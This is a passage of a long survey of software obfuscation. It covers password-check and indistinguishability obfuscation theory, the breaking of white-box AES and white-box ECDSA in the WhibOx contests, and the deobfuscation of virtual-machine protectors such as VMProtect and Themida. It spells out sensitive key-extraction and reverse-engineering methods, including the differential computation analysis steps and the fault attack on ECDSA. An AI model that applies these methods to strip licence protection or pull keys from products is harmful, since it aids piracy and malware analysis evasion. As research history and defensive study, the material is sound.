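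Real programs have to use a function that someone can write down, and the usual tools are not enough to protect *p*. An ordinary one-way function may be hard to invert and still reveal the first bit of *p*. A pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random, protects *p* only if *p* was chosen at random, and people do not choose passwords that way.

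Wee's solution uses a permutation π, a function that rearranges the strings of *n* bits. The obfuscator applies π repeatedly to the password *p* to produce 3*n* values, *p*, π(*p*), π(π(*p*)) and so on. For each value, it picks a random subset of the bit positions and records whether the number of 1s there is odd or even. The obfuscated program contains the subsets and the 3*n* recorded bits. A wrong password has a 1 in 2^(3*n*) chance of matching all the recorded bits.

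To prove this secure, Wee builds, for each attacker, a simulator with a list of weak passwords written into it. A password is weak if the attacker's output changes noticeably when the password's stored bits are replaced with random bits. The simulator tries every password on the list. If one works, the simulator has found *p*, so it can create the stored bits itself and run the attacker on them. If none works, it runs the attacker on random bits, and the output is almost the same as on the real stored bits because *p* is not on the list.

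The simulator is efficient only if the list is short. To guarantee this, Wee makes the very strong assumption that an attacker of any polynomial size can invert π on at most a polynomial number of inputs. Standard assumptions let the attacker invert π on far more inputs, as long as they make up a negligible share of the total. Wee shows that something similar to the stronger assumption is unavoidable, without arguing that it is reasonable. An obfuscated password check is a circuit, and finding the password means finding an input that the circuit accepts. If some algorithm could do this for circuits in general noticeably faster than by trying every input, it would find the password faster than any simulator could, and nobody could obfuscate point functions. Even with the assumption, Wee achieves only a slightly relaxed form of VBB security, in which the simulator may be larger the more closely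 it must match the attacker. The 2001 theorem rules out this relaxed form for general programs too.

The guarantee does not make weak passwords safe, because someone who steals the stored value can still try a list of likely passwords, just as a person with only black-box access could.

Protecting the comparison alone also leaves the weakness from the first section, since an attacker can overwrite the jump that follows it. If the vendor could give VBB security to the whole program, including the check, overwriting the jump would gain the attacker nothing, because someone who has only black-box access and does not know the code only ever sees the program stop. Canetti and Dakdouk, in *Obfuscating Point Functions with Multibit Output* (2008), take a step in this direction with functions that, on the right input, return a stored string instead of just a 1. The string could be a key that decrypts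 the rest of the program. To learn anything about the string, an attacker essentially has to find the right input by exhaustive search. This holds even when there are few enough candidates to make that search feasible.

### What the attacker already knows

The definition so far assumes that the attacker starts with only the obfuscated program. Goldwasser and Kalai, in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* (2005), argue that real attackers almost always know something more. They give the attacker and the simulator the same extra information and ask whether having the code still gives the attacker no advantage.

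An attacker's extra information may be related to the program's secrets. In one of their examples, Alice gives her assistant, Bob, an obfuscated program that decrypts only her messages about travel, and later gives him another that decrypts only her messages about recruiting. Both programs contain the same key, so each might help Bob attack the other. If the second program had come from someone else with a separate key, it would be independent of the key in the first.

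VBB obfuscation is impossible for some programs less contrived than the 2001 counterexample, even when attackers have only independent extra information. Goldwasser and Kalai consider programs that process a request only if it comes with the solution to a puzzle, much as an authority might sign a certificate only for someone who proves their identity. If the puzzles come from an NP-complete problem (one of the hardest in NP) and the program computes a pseudorandom function, a secure encryption or a suitable digital signature, no obfuscator can give it VBB security against such attackers. The proof needs no unproved assumption.

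Goldwasser and Kalai prove that one of two limits applies when an attacker has information related to the program. Either no obfuscator can protect any pseudorandom function, secure encryption scheme or randomised signature scheme, or obfuscators fail on a much simpler kind of program, which reveals one hidden bit to anyone who solves a public puzzle. They could not determine which.

Password checks are easier to protect. Goldwasser and Kalai show that any obfuscator that protects point functions also protects them against attackers who have information independent of the password. Information related to the password is harder to handle, and it arises whenever someone uses the same password on two systems. A 1997 construction by Ran Canetti withstands it, under a strong number-theoretic assumption and a relaxed definition, but Goldwasser and Kalai think that Wee's probably does not.

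### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a definition that does without the simulator. An obfuscator provides indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) if, for any two programs *P*₁ and *P*₂ of the same size that compute the same function, no efficient attacker can tell their obfuscations apart:

```
| Pr[ A(O(P1)) = 1 ]  -  Pr[ A(O(P2)) = 1 ] |  ≤  ε(size of P1)
```

*Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* (Barak, 2016) gives the example of a program with a credit card number in a comment. Changing the number does not change what the program does, so the obfuscated program must not reveal the number.

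The 2001 counterexample does not rule out iO. Anyone who has a program equivalent to the combined Lock and Tester can learn its secrets, but iO requires only that the obfuscations of all such programs be indistinguishable.

An obfuscator with unlimited time can achieve iO by going through all circuits of the same size as the original in alphabetical order and outputting the first that computes the same function. Two equivalent circuits of equal size get the same obfuscation, so nobody can tell which one was obfuscated. The search is infeasible because there are up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ circuits with a description of 1,000 bits. If P equalled NP, meaning that computers could solve every NP problem efficiently, the obfuscator could find the right circuit quickly.

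This trivial obfuscator also shows how little iO may hide. For the licence check, it might well output "if *x* = 4821 then start the program", which is about the simplest way to write that function. Goldwasser and Rothblum found an efficient obfuscator that does the same for ordered binary decision diagrams. These are a restricted kind of program, written as flowcharts that read their input bits once, in a fixed order. Each function has a unique smallest diagram, which a computer can find quickly from any other diagram for that function. Replacing a diagram with the smallest one therefore gives perfect iO within this format, but anyone can read the password off the smallest diagram for a password check.

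So iO can protect secrets only when combined with an assumption that some other problem is hard. *One-Way Functions and (Im)perfect Obfuscation* (Komargodski, Moran and colleagues, 2014) notes that if P equalled NP, iO would exist but one-way functions would not, and most of cryptography would be impossible. VBB obfuscation, by contrast, would yield one-way functions even if it worked only for point functions. The paper also proves that a mild extra assumption is enough for iO to yield them. If an efficient iO obfuscator exists and no efficient randomised algorithm solves all NP problems, even at only occasional input lengths, then one-way functions exist.

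### Two versions of the licence check

Suppose everyone knows the formula in the licence check and only the stored value is secret. There are 10,007 possible remainders but only 10,000 four-digit codes, and no two codes give the same remainder. Seven remainders therefore never occur: 9893, 9910, 9927, 9944, 9961, 9978 and 9995.

A vendor who wants to ship a disabled copy can store any of these seven values, and the program will reject every code. In this case, iO hides which of the seven the vendor stored. A program that stores 9893 has the same size and behaviour as one that stores 9995, so no efficient attacker can tell from the obfuscated copy which one the vendor used.

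The working copy stores 1906 and accepts 4821. If the vendor stored 1907 instead, the program would accept 6587. Because these two programs behave differently, the definition of iO doesn't guarantee that an attacker can't tell their obfuscations apart. With four-digit codes the vendor loses nothing by this, since anyone can find the difference by typing in codes. But if the code is long and random and the formula is a one-way function, the two programs differ only on inputs that nobody could find by querying them. VBB obfuscation would then hide the stored value, but the definition of iO still wouldn't guarantee that the two obfuscations are indistinguishable.

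Barak and colleagues proposed a stronger notion, differing-inputs obfuscation, to cover such cases. It requires that anyone who can tell two obfuscated programs apart can also find an input on which the programs give different outputs.

### The best possible obfuscation

Goldwasser and Rothblum found another interpretation of iO that better shows its value for protecting a working copy of a program. They call an obfuscator best-possible if anything an efficient attacker can extract from *O*(*P*₁) could also be extracted by an efficient algorithm from any other program *P*₂ of the same size and behaviour as *P*₁. The obfuscated program may still leak information, but no equivalent program the size of *P*₁ leaks less.

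For efficient obfuscators, this requirement is equivalent to iO. To prove that iO implies it, let the algorithm obfuscate *P*₂ and run the attacker on the result. Since iO makes *O*(*P*₁) and *O*(*P*₂) indistinguishable, the attacker extracts the same information from both. The algorithm has to run the obfuscator, so it is efficient only if the obfuscator is, and the argument therefore does not apply to the trivial alphabetical search.

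A vendor can use this by padding a program with useless instructions before obfuscating it. For example, the vendor could start with a licence check that compares *x* with a long secret code *p*, and pad it to the size of Wee's version, which stores only scrambled bits. The two programs then have equal size and, except with negligible probability, the same behaviour. An attacker who could learn *p* from the obfuscated padded check could also learn it from the obfuscated version of Wee's program, and so from Wee's program itself. Under Wee's assumption, an attacker given Wee's program can do no better than guess *p*. So iO protects *p* even though the vendor's original program contains it in the clear.

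The guarantee is still relative, because the best possible obfuscation reveals any secret that every equivalent program of that size reveals. It also has to depend on limits to the attacker's computing power. Goldwasser and Rothblum proved that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse if an efficient obfuscator could make equivalent programs indistinguishable even to an attacker with unlimited computing power, and that this would follow even if the obfuscator handled only 3-SAT formulas. Most complexity theorists consider such a collapse very unlikely.

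Barak recalls an objection that made iO look useless at first. Proving that iO protects a key seems to require an equivalent program that does not leak the key, but a vendor who had such a program could ship it instead. In the licence check, for example, the padding argument depends on Wee's construction, which the vendor could have used directly. From 2013, cryptographers found less direct arguments that avoid this problem, along with the first candidate constructions of iO for general programs, which a later section describes.

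## 2002 to 2024: hiding keys inside programs

The 2001 theorem left open whether an obfuscator could protect a standard cipher with a secret key built in, which vendors wanted to ship. Film players, for example, contain such a cipher, and anyone who extracts the key can decrypt films without the player, as the DeCSS programmers did with Xing's key. White-box cryptography is the attempt to write the cipher so that someone who can inspect and alter the program as it runs still can't extract the key.

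An ordinary implementation does nothing to hide its key from someone who controls the machine. Chow, Eisen and colleagues explain in *White-Box Cryptography and an AES Implementation* (2002) that a simple debugger shows the key at the moment the program uses it, and that malicious software can find it by searching memory for data that looks unusually random. Chow and colleagues, who worked at Cloakware, argue that hiding the key is worthwhile even though the machine's owner can still decrypt by running the program. One person's continued use of one compromised machine does little damage, they reason, while a published key lets everyone else bypass the protection too.

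### Turning AES into tables

Their example was AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which encrypts 16 bytes at a time. With a 128-bit key, it works in ten rounds. A typical round combines each byte with a byte of key material, replaces the result using a fixed public table *S*, moves the bytes around, and mixes them in groups of four. The combining operation is exclusive or, written ⊕, which gives a 1 in each position where the bits of two numbers differ and a 0 where they match.

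Chow and colleagues merged the key into the substitution *S*. For a key byte *k*, the program stores a table *T*(*x*) = *S*(*x* ⊕ *k*), so *k* never appears in memory by itself. The table alone gives almost no protection, because *S* is public and anyone can compare *T* with *S* to find *k*. The protection comes from scrambling one table's output with a random encoding that the next table undoes.

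A toy cipher with two-bit values, 0 to 3, illustrates the idea. Let *S* turn 0, 1, 2, 3 into 1, 3, 0, 2. The program applies a table *T* with key 2, then a table *R* with key 1. The vendor picks a random encoding *G*, which here turns 0, 1, 2, 3 into 2, 3, 1, 0. The vendor applies *G* to every output of *T* to get *T′*, and builds *R′*, which undoes *G* and then applies *R*.

| *x* | *T*(*x*) = *S*(*x* ⊕ 2) | *R*(*x*) = *S*(*x* ⊕ 1) | *T′*(*x*) | *R′*(*x*) |
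|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On input 0, *T* gives 0, which *R* turns into 3. In the released program, *T′* gives 2, which *R′* also turns into 3. An attacker who saw *T* could find the key, since *T*(0) = 0 and *S* gives 0 only on input 2. But *T′* alone is consistent with every key. If the key were 0, for instance, an encoding that turned 0, 1, 2, 3 into 3, 2, 0, 1 would have produced the same *T′*.

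For real AES, the vendor would like to encode whole bytes this way, but the mixing step has to combine encoded values. A table that combines two encoded bytes needs 65,536 entries, and the program needs many such tables. Chow and colleagues therefore encoded each 4-bit half of a byte separately, which reduces each of these tables to 256 entries. To make up for the smaller encodings, they added linear scrambling steps that spread each bit over 8 or 32 others. The finished program has 770,048 bytes of tables and makes 3,104 lookups per block, compared with 4,352 bytes and about 300 operations for a fast ordinary version.

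An attacker can also copy out the whole routine without looking for the key, as in the counterfeit media player. Researchers call this code lifting, and *How Not to Protect Your IP* (2021) warns that a scheme that only prevents key extraction may offer no security at all. Chow and colleagues addressed code lifting with external encodings. The cipher takes input that one part of the system has scrambled and returns output that another part must unscramble, so the lifted routine doesn't compute AES by itself.

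They did not claim lasting security. They did not know whether the impossibility theorem covered ciphers like AES, and aimed for "a usefully dark shade of gray" rather than a true black box. As a rough measure of security, they estimated how many combinations of encodings could have produced a given table. The weakest kind of table had about 2⁴⁸, which a processor of the time could search in roughly three days. They also warned that such counts matter only if no attack can avoid the search.

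### Combining tables to cancel the encodings

Matthias Jacob, Dan Boneh and Edward Felten broke a sister design for DES, the older standard cipher, in the year the design appeared. They extracted its key by injecting errors and watching how the output changed. The AES design lasted two years, until Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi (2005), in *Cryptanalysis of a White Box AES Implementation*, found a way to avoid the search.

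The attack combines tables instead of examining them one at a time. In the toy cipher, an attacker can apply *T′* and then *R′*, which cancels *G*. The combined table turns 0, 1, 2, 3 into 3, 2, 1, 0, and only 4 of the 16 possible key pairs do that. In the real program, the attacker joins the tables of one round into boxes that each take four bytes in and give four bytes out. The encodings inside each box cancel, leaving only those at its edges.

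To remove an encoding at the edge, the attacker varies one input byte *x*, holds the other three fixed, and watches one output byte:

```
y = Q( f(x) ⊕ b )
```

Here *Q* is the secret output encoding, *f* contains the key and the input encoding, and *b* depends on the three fixed bytes. Changing one of those bytes replaces *b* with some other value *b′*. The attacker has both versions as lists of 256 values, so it is easy to run the second backwards and then the first forwards. The unknown *f* drops out:

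```
z  →  Q( Q⁻¹(z) ⊕ b ⊕ b′ )
```

Trying every value of the changed byte gives 256 functions of this form, which differ only in the constant. Billet and colleagues proved that these functions determine *Q* except for an affine part, meaning a linear transformation plus a constant. They recovered the affine part using the public coefficients of the AES mixing step. Doing this for neighbouring rounds yields the key bytes of two rounds, which can be put in order using the AES rule that derives each round's key from the previous one.

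The attack takes fewer than 2³⁰ steps, about a billion, which a PC can do in a few minutes. Finding the key by brute force would take up to 2¹²⁸ steps. The count of 2⁴⁸ did not protect the key, because it measured how little one table reveals in isolation.

Ludo Tolhuizen sped up the attack's slowest phase in 2012, and Lepoint, Rivain and colleagues (2014), in *Two Attacks on a White-Box AES Implementation*, reduced the total to 2²², about four million steps. After Tolhuizen's improvement, most of the remaining work was testing whether candidate functions were affine, using all 256 values each time. Lepoint and colleagues noticed that four values are usually enough to rule out a candidate. They also found an unrelated attack that takes the same number of steps.

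Attempts at repair failed. In 2010 Mohamed Karroumi proposed a version that used alternative but equivalent forms of AES, and argued that the attack would now take 2⁹³ steps. Lepoint and colleagues showed that it was the same implementation as the 2002 one, so the attack still took 2²² steps. *White-Box Cryptography* (Alpirez Bock, Bos and colleagues, 2019) reports that attackers had broken two other repaired designs in 2¹⁷ and 2³² steps, and that every published white-box design for a standard cipher had been broken. A later section covers a 2026 attempt to learn from these failures.

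Billet and colleagues noted that parts of their attack depend on details of AES. They saw no evidence that a strong white-box cipher is impossible, only that building one is hard.

### Finding keys without understanding the program

All of these algebraic attacks require the attacker to know what kind of encodings the program uses and which tables do which part of the cipher. Someone who has only a compiled product must work that out first, often through several layers of ordinary obfuscation, and vendors relied on that difficulty. *Hiding your White-Box Designs is Not Enough* (Teuwen, 2016) presented differential computation analysis, an attack that skips this step.

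The method comes from smart cards. In the late 1990s researchers found that a chip's power consumption varies slightly with the data it handles, and that by averaging many measurements they could recover its key. In software the attacker does not need a power meter, because an instrumentation tool can record every memory access exactly, with no noise. To find one byte of an AES key, the attacker proceeds as follows:

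1. Run the program on many random inputs and record each run as a long string of 0s and 1s, such as the addresses it reads.
2. Guess the key byte *k*. For each input byte *p*, calculate one bit of *S*(*p* ⊕ *k*), which the cipher would compute in its first round if the guess were right.
3. Put the recordings in two piles according to that bit, and average each pile position by position.
4. Subtract one average from the other and look for a peak.

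If the guess is right, the average recordings in the piles differ wherever the program handles the predicted value, even if the program disguises it. A wrong guess sorts the recordings more or less at random, so the averages are nearly equal. The attacker tries 256 guesses for each of the 16 key bytes, or 4,096 in all.

Full 8-bit random encodings would destroy the correlation, but the 4-bit encodings used as a compromise usually leave some of it. If one bit of a 4-bit value is 0, the value is one of eight possibilities, and the encoding maps those eight to a fixed set of eight values. A given bit of the encoded value shows no correlation only if exactly four of the values in that set have a 1 in that position, which seldom happens for all the bits at once. Alpirez Bock and colleagues built 10,000 tables with random 4-bit encodings, and the attack found the right key for 9,997. The linear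 scrambling can hide a single bit, but an attacker can test combinations of bits instead. The researchers estimate that this makes the attack only about four times slower in practice.

Differential computation analysis also worked on public challenges. Brecht Wyseur posted a white-box DES program in 2007 that nobody solved until 2012. The new method needed 65 recordings and less than an hour, including the time to download the program. A program based on Karroumi's design required about 500 recordings, which a laptop collected in 200 seconds and analysed in under 30 seconds.

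The attack works only if the attacker knows the true inputs or outputs of the cipher. It failed on a 2013 challenge that had external encodings at both ends, because the program did not include the matching parts. Alpirez Bock and colleagues recovered that key only after what they call a painful de-obfuscation, followed by an algebraic attack. They consider such programs of limited practical use, because the programs no longer compute a standard cipher and because the attacker can often observe the unscrambled data elsewhere in a complete product.

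Chip makers defend against power analysis by mixing fresh random numbers into the computation. Bos and Michiels, two of the attack's inventors, point out that this defense does not work in software, because the attacker can switch off the random number generator.

### The WhibOx contests

Since 2017, a series of public contests called WhibOx has let designers and attackers test each other. A designer submits a C program with a secret key inside. The organisers publish the source code at once, and anyone who recovers the key has broken the program. Neither side has to explain its methods or give a real name.

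| Contest | Cipher or signature | Entries | Unbroken at the close | Longest survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES | 94 | 0 | 28 days |
| 2019 | AES | 27 | 3 | 51 days |
| 2021 | ECDSA | 97 | 0 | at most 2 days |
| 2024 | ECDSA | 47 | 0 | almost 5 days |

In WhibOx's *CHES 2017 Capture the Flag Challenge* (2017), an entry that survived *n* days earned *n*(*n* + 1)/2 points. The winners, Alex Biryukov and Aleksei Udovenko of the University of Luxembourg, scored 406 points, which corresponds to 28 days, while the runner-up scored 78, which corresponds to 12 days.

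The second contest rewarded faster and smaller programs and gave extra points to attackers who could decrypt a message without finding the key. In the results that WhibOx (2019) presented, every such decryption came after a complete break. Many designers submitted just before the deadline, which left attackers only three weeks to work on those programs. Biryukov and Udovenko won again, and three entries were unbroken when the contest closed. According to the encyclopedia article *White box cryptography*, attackers broke these too, 51 days after publication.

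WhibOx (2021) then changed the task to ECDSA, a widely used digital signature scheme, so the later survival times say little about whether designers were improving. ECDSA turned out to be a harder thing to protect. To sign a message with hash *h*, the program chooses a number *k*, computes a value *r* from it, and outputs *r* together with

```
s = (h + r × d) / k     (modulo a fixed prime)
```

where *d* is the secret key. The 2021 rules required the same message to give the same signature, so *k* had to be the same every time. An attacker can sign a message normally, then sign it again while altering *r* in memory after the program has chosen *k*. The two outputs give two linear equations in the two unknowns, *k* and *d*, which anyone can solve. Bauer, Drexler and colleagues (2022), in *Attacks Against White-Box ECDSA and Discussion of Countermeasures*, found white-box ECDSA especially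 susceptible to induced errors of this kind.

WhibOx (2024) allowed random choices of *k*. The best entry, from the security company IDEMIA, lasted almost five days before it was broken. One team broke 46 of the 47 entries.

The totals include some very weak programs. Ledger, which makes hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, found that some entries contained the key as plain text, while others ran on an encrypted virtual machine. The survival time of the best entries is therefore more informative than the number broken.

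### Secret designs and frequent updates

Companies kept selling white-box products throughout. Hubain and Teuwen (2016), in *Design de cryptographie white box*, write that the industry responded to the academic breaks by keeping the design secret and adding layers of obfuscation, integrity checks and code that interferes with debuggers. *White-box cryptography*, a post by the European research network ECRYPT, acknowledges that this can make products hard to break in practice, because the known algebraic attacks do not apply directly to an unknown design.

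Vendors also replace the program and its key regularly, as Chow and colleagues recommended from the start. An attacker then has to extract the key before the next update, or it may be useless. This works much better for a live football match than for a film that people will still want to watch in ten years, and updates are hard to enforce on devices that rarely connect to the internet. A later section covers how useful such a delay is.

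The contests are an imperfect test of this practice. Attackers received C source code for a program that only encrypted or signed, whereas a product hides the cipher inside a large compiled application. Contest entries also had to compute the standard algorithm, so designers could not use external encodings, the defence that stopped differential computation analysis on the 2013 challenge. A real product might well last longer than the best entries did. But contestants competed for fame and at most a few hundred dollars, and a pirate has far more to gain from a key that unlocks a film catalogue.

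The contests are better evidence about the effect of secrecy of design alone. Designers did not have to reveal how their programs worked, and attackers found the keys anyway, usually within days. Changing the key every week would have kept a vendor ahead of attackers if it used one of the strongest AES entries, but not if it used any of the ECDSA entries. Even with AES, the first break may take weeks and the next one much less time. Alpirez Bock and colleagues report that once they had automated their attack on Wyseur's challenge, extracting a key from another program of the same design took seconds. So a vendor gains little by changing only the key and has to keep inventing new designs.

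*How Not to Protect Your IP* examines three unpublished white-box schemes that vendors of chip-design software had built into their tools to protect customers' circuit designs. It recovers the secret key from all three.

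## 2005 to 2022: virtual machines, disguised arithmetic and automatic analysis

Control-flow flattening hides the order of a program's instructions but leaves the instructions in the file. Commercial obfuscators such as VMProtect and Themida replace the instructions too. They translate a sensitive function into instructions for an invented processor, then add an interpreter to the program to carry them out. This technique is called virtual-machine protection, or virtualisation. Malware authors use it, as do game publishers through products such as Denuvo.

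### The licence check on an invented processor

After translation, the licence check might look like this, where program[0] means the first number in the list:

```
program = 3, 17, 9, 5, 4, 10007, 2, 1906

r = x, and position = 0
repeat:
    code = program[position], and n = program[position + 1]
    choose one line by the value of code:
        2: if r = n then start the program, otherwise stop
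        3: r = r * n
        4: r = remainder of r after division by n
        9: r = r + n
    position = position + 2
```

A decompiler recovers the loop and treats the list as data. The loop would look the same whatever formula the list encoded, so an analyst learns almost nothing about the check from the decompiled code. In this toy version, the analyst can still spot 17 and 1906 in the list. A real obfuscator disguises such constants and numbers the operations at random, so 3 might mean "multiply" in one protected program and "add" in another.

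An analyst can copy an encrypted program from memory once it has decrypted itself. Rolles points out in *Unpacking Virtualization Obfuscators* (2009) that a virtualised program's original instructions never appear in memory, because the obfuscator permanently destroys them.

The loop also makes static analysis less precise. A tool that works out which values a variable can hold usually keeps one record for each place in the code. Every multiplication in the hidden program happens at the same place in the interpreter, so the record mixes their values. *Towards Static Analysis of Virtualization-Obfuscated Binaries* (Kinder, 2012) kept a separate record for each value of the interpreter's position counter. This restored the lost precision, though only on a toy example.

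### Recovering the interpreter by hand

Rolles's method relies on the fact that obfuscators create each customer's processor by varying a template. An analyst who understands the template can therefore automate most of the work on later programs.

VMProtect's invented processor has few instructions. It has no AND, XOR or subtraction, and builds them from addition and NOR, which gives 1 only where both bits are 0. To compute *a* AND *b*, it computes NOR(NOR(*a*, *a*), NOR(*b*, *b*)). Rolles worked out what each instruction does, then wrote a tool that recognises the same instructions in other protected programs. The paid version of VMProtect scattered useless instructions among the real ones but left the real ones unchanged, so ordinary text patterns were enough to find them.

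The tool then translates the hidden program into a simpler language and simplifies it with compiler techniques such as constant propagation. In one example, sixteen instructions that pushed, popped and added numbers did nothing but subtract 84 from a register. Rolles printed one recovered stretch of code beside the original, and the two are nearly identical. The paper does not report how often the method succeeds, and someone has to repeat the manual step for every new obfuscator.

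### Simplifying a record of the run

Sharif, Lanzi and colleagues (2009), in *Automatic reverse engineering of malware emulators*, automated part of the manual step. Their tool runs the malware and uses the pattern of memory accesses to find the position counter. An obfuscator's author can defeat such a tool by building an interpreter that accesses memory in a different pattern.

Yadegari, Johannesmeyer and colleagues, in *A Generic Approach to Automatic Deobfuscation of Executable Code* (2015), therefore tried to assume as little as possible about the obfuscation. They record a trace, which is the list of all the instructions that ran, and mark every value that depends on the program's input. This marking is called taint analysis. In the virtualised licence check, *r* depends on what the user typed, but the position counter, the instruction codes and the constants are the same for every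 user. The tool can replace those with fixed numbers and delete the bookkeeping, which leaves:

```
r = x * 17
r = r + 5
r = remainder of r after division by 10007
if r = 1906 then start the program, otherwise stop
```

The marking has to be precise because obfuscated code often packs bits from different values into one byte, and a tool that marks whole bytes treats far too much as input. On a binary search routine, marking whole bytes barely improved on the obfuscated version, while marking single bits and recording which input each came from gave a result close to the original.

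Yadegari and colleagues tested four commercial obfuscators on eleven programs, nine of which were malware or parts of malware. They compared control flow graphs by counting the links and blocks they would have to add or delete to turn one graph into the other. A score of 100% means the graphs are identical.

| Obfuscator | Similarity to original, obfuscated | Similarity to original, simplified |
|---|---|---|
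| Code Virtualizer | 23% | 87% |
| ExeCryptor | 9% | 86% |
| Themida | 8% | 85% |
| VMProtect | 17% | 81% |

The worst result was 46%, for a compression program protected with VMProtect. The results omit two programs protected with Themida because the tracing software crashed on them. Four other programs ran inside two or three nested interpreters, and their simplified versions still averaged 84%. The longest trace, of 57 million instructions, took 79 minutes to simplify.

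A recovered program with a similar graph may still compute the wrong result. A trace also covers only one run, so the tool uses symbolic execution to find inputs that make the program take other branches.

### Rebuilding a program that runs

In *Symbolic deobfuscation* (2018), Salwan, Bardin and Potet set the stricter goal of producing a working program without the interpreter. Their tool also marks what depends on the input, then turns each trace into a formula. A solver finds inputs that make the program take other paths. The tool then joins the formulas and compiles them into a new program.

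The researchers used Tigress to protect twenty hash functions in 46 ways each, which made 920 samples. Hash functions scramble an input into a short value and are typical of the code that vendors protect. The tool rebuilt all 920 samples, about 80% of them in less than five seconds each. Each rebuilt program gave the right output on 4,000 test inputs, and the researchers checked 50 of the programs by hand. Obfuscation had made the programs six times as large on average, while the rebuilt ones were smaller than the originals.

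The Tigress developers had also published a challenge of 35 virtual machines, and solvers had broken only the easiest group of five. Salwan and colleagues solved 25, including those five. The other ten generated machine code while running, which the tool did not support. The hardest machine they solved executed 140 million instructions, which the tool reduced to 320 in a little over two hours.

These programs suited the attack because each had only one or two paths. The tool has to explore every path to recover a whole program, and Salwan and colleagues set the practical limit at about 100 paths. It also could not handle programs that use the input to choose a memory address, as much ordinary software does. Recovering a hash function does not invert it, so an attacker who recovered a licence check built on one would still not learn the licence code.

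Analysts of real malware still did much of the work themselves. In 2022 the security company ESET described a partly automatic attack on Wslink, malware protected by several layers of virtual machine. According to ESET's news site, WeLiveSecurity (2022), the researchers tried the attack on parts of the code but did not complete the analysis, because they had found an unprotected copy.

### Disguised arithmetic

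A defender can disguise the hidden program as well as the interpreter, so that an attacker who strips away the interpreter finds unreadable formulas. The usual disguise is mixed Boolean-arithmetic, which combines ordinary arithmetic with operations on single bits. Yongxin Zhou and colleagues introduced it in 2007. One of the simplest identities is:

```
x + y = (x XOR y) + 2 * (x AND y)
```

XOR is the exclusive or used in AES, and AND gives 1 where both bits are 1. In binary, 5 is 101 and 3 is 011. Their XOR is 110, or 6, and their AND is 001, or 1, so the right-hand side is 6 + 2 × 1 = 8. The identity is addition with carrying. XOR adds each binary column without the carry, AND gives 1 in the columns that produce a carry, and doubling moves each carry one column to the left.

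In the licence check, an obfuscator could replace 17*x* + 5 with (17*x* XOR 5) + 2 × (17*x* AND 5), then disguise the new addition in the same way, and so on. Algebra software has rules for arithmetic and for bitwise operations, but few for expressions that mix them.

The simplest disguises are linear, which means that they add up multiples of bitwise expressions and never multiply variables together. Bitwise operations treat each binary column separately, and in any column two variables have only four possible combinations of bits. A table with four rows therefore covers every case:

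| *x* | *y* | *x* XOR *y* | *x* AND *y* | (*x* XOR *y*) + 2(*x* AND *y*) | *x* + *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The last two columns agree, which proves the identity for numbers of any length. For 5 and 3, the units bits are 1 and 1, for which the table gives 2. The twos bits are 0 and 1, and the fours bits are 1 and 0. The table gives 1 for each of these pairs. The total is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 1 × 4, which is again 8.

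Any linear expression in *x* and *y*, even one that fills a page, is determined by four numbers. An attacker computes them and looks for a short expression with the same four. Five variables require 32 numbers, which a computer can still handle easily. A tool called MBA-Blast exploits this link between single bits and whole numbers.

Multiplying variables together mixes the columns, so the table is no longer enough to determine what the expression computes. Simplifying mixed expressions is NP-hard in general, but that result, like Wang's theorem about jumps, covers only the worst case.

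### Fitting a formula to samples

In *Syntia* (2017), Blazytko, Contag and colleagues looked only at what the disguised formula computes, not at how it is written. Suppose a piece of code turns 5 and 3 into 8, 10 and 13 into 23, and 16 and 3 into 19. Anyone can guess that it adds, however long the code is. Program synthesis means constructing a program automatically from a specification, which here is a set of sample inputs and outputs.

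Their tool, Syntia, searches for the formula with Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in programs that play Go. It starts with a blank and fills it with a variable or an operation on further blanks. To evaluate a half-finished formula such as "*x* plus something", it completes the formula at random and measures how close the outputs are to the sampled ones, for example by their numerical distance and the number of bits that differ. It tries many kinds of formula at first and later concentrates on the most promising.

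Blazytko and colleagues generated 500 random formulas with up to five inputs and disguised each one twice with Tigress. This turns *x* + *y* + *z*, which has five symbols, into an expression with 383. Syntia found 448 of the 500 formulas in one run, at about four seconds each, and four more runs brought the total to 489. They also used Syntia against VMProtect and Themida, cutting traces wherever the interpreter moved from one handler to the next. A handler is the part of an interpreter that carries out one kind of instruction, such as the line "r = r * n" above. Syntia recovered over 94% of the arithmetic handlers.

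A formula that fits the samples may still be wrong on other inputs. *AI-based Blackbox Code Deobfuscation* (2021) describes such methods as rarely sound or complete, but often good enough. Syntia would fail on the licence check as a whole, because nearly every random code makes the program stop, and "always stop" fits those samples. Synthesis works on handlers because each does something simple that shows up on almost any input.

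### Making the attacks expensive

The most direct defence against Salwan's method is to put one virtual machine inside another. For the hash function MD5, one level made the program 10 times slower, two levels 100 times and three levels 6,800 times. Salwan and colleagues handled two levels on a laptop and three on a rented cloud computer. The attack's running time grew in proportion to the length of the trace, so adding levels slows the vendor's customers by about the same factor as the attacker. In cryptography, by contrast, a slightly longer key barely slows the user and can multiply the attacker's work by millions.

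Other designs try to make the attacker's work grow faster than the program's running time. *Characterizing the Strength of Software Obfuscation Against Automated Attacks* (Bănescu, 2017) models attacks as search problems and looks for changes to a program that enlarge the search. One change, the range divider, adds a branch that depends on the input and leads to two different-looking versions of the same code. The program runs only one version, but symbolic execution has to explore both. If twenty branches each test a different bit of a long licence code, symbolic execution faces about a million paths. The branches have to depend on the input because an attacker could otherwise use taint analysis to remove them.

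Salwan and colleagues suggested two more ways to stop their tool. A defender could make the interpreter's bookkeeping depend on the input, so that the tool can no longer separate the bookkeeping from the hidden program. A defender could also make a branch compare a hash of the input with a fixed value, since solvers cannot recover the input from the hash. The researchers warned that such defences are hard to implement well and that their effect is hard to predict.

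*Hiding in the Particles* (2020) adapts return-oriented programming, a technique intruders use to run code on a machine that blocks foreign programs. They chain fragments of code already on the machine, each ending in a "return" instruction that leads to the next. Yadegari and colleagues had already simplified programs written this way, so the 2020 design adds three kinds of encoding meant to resist automatic analysis.

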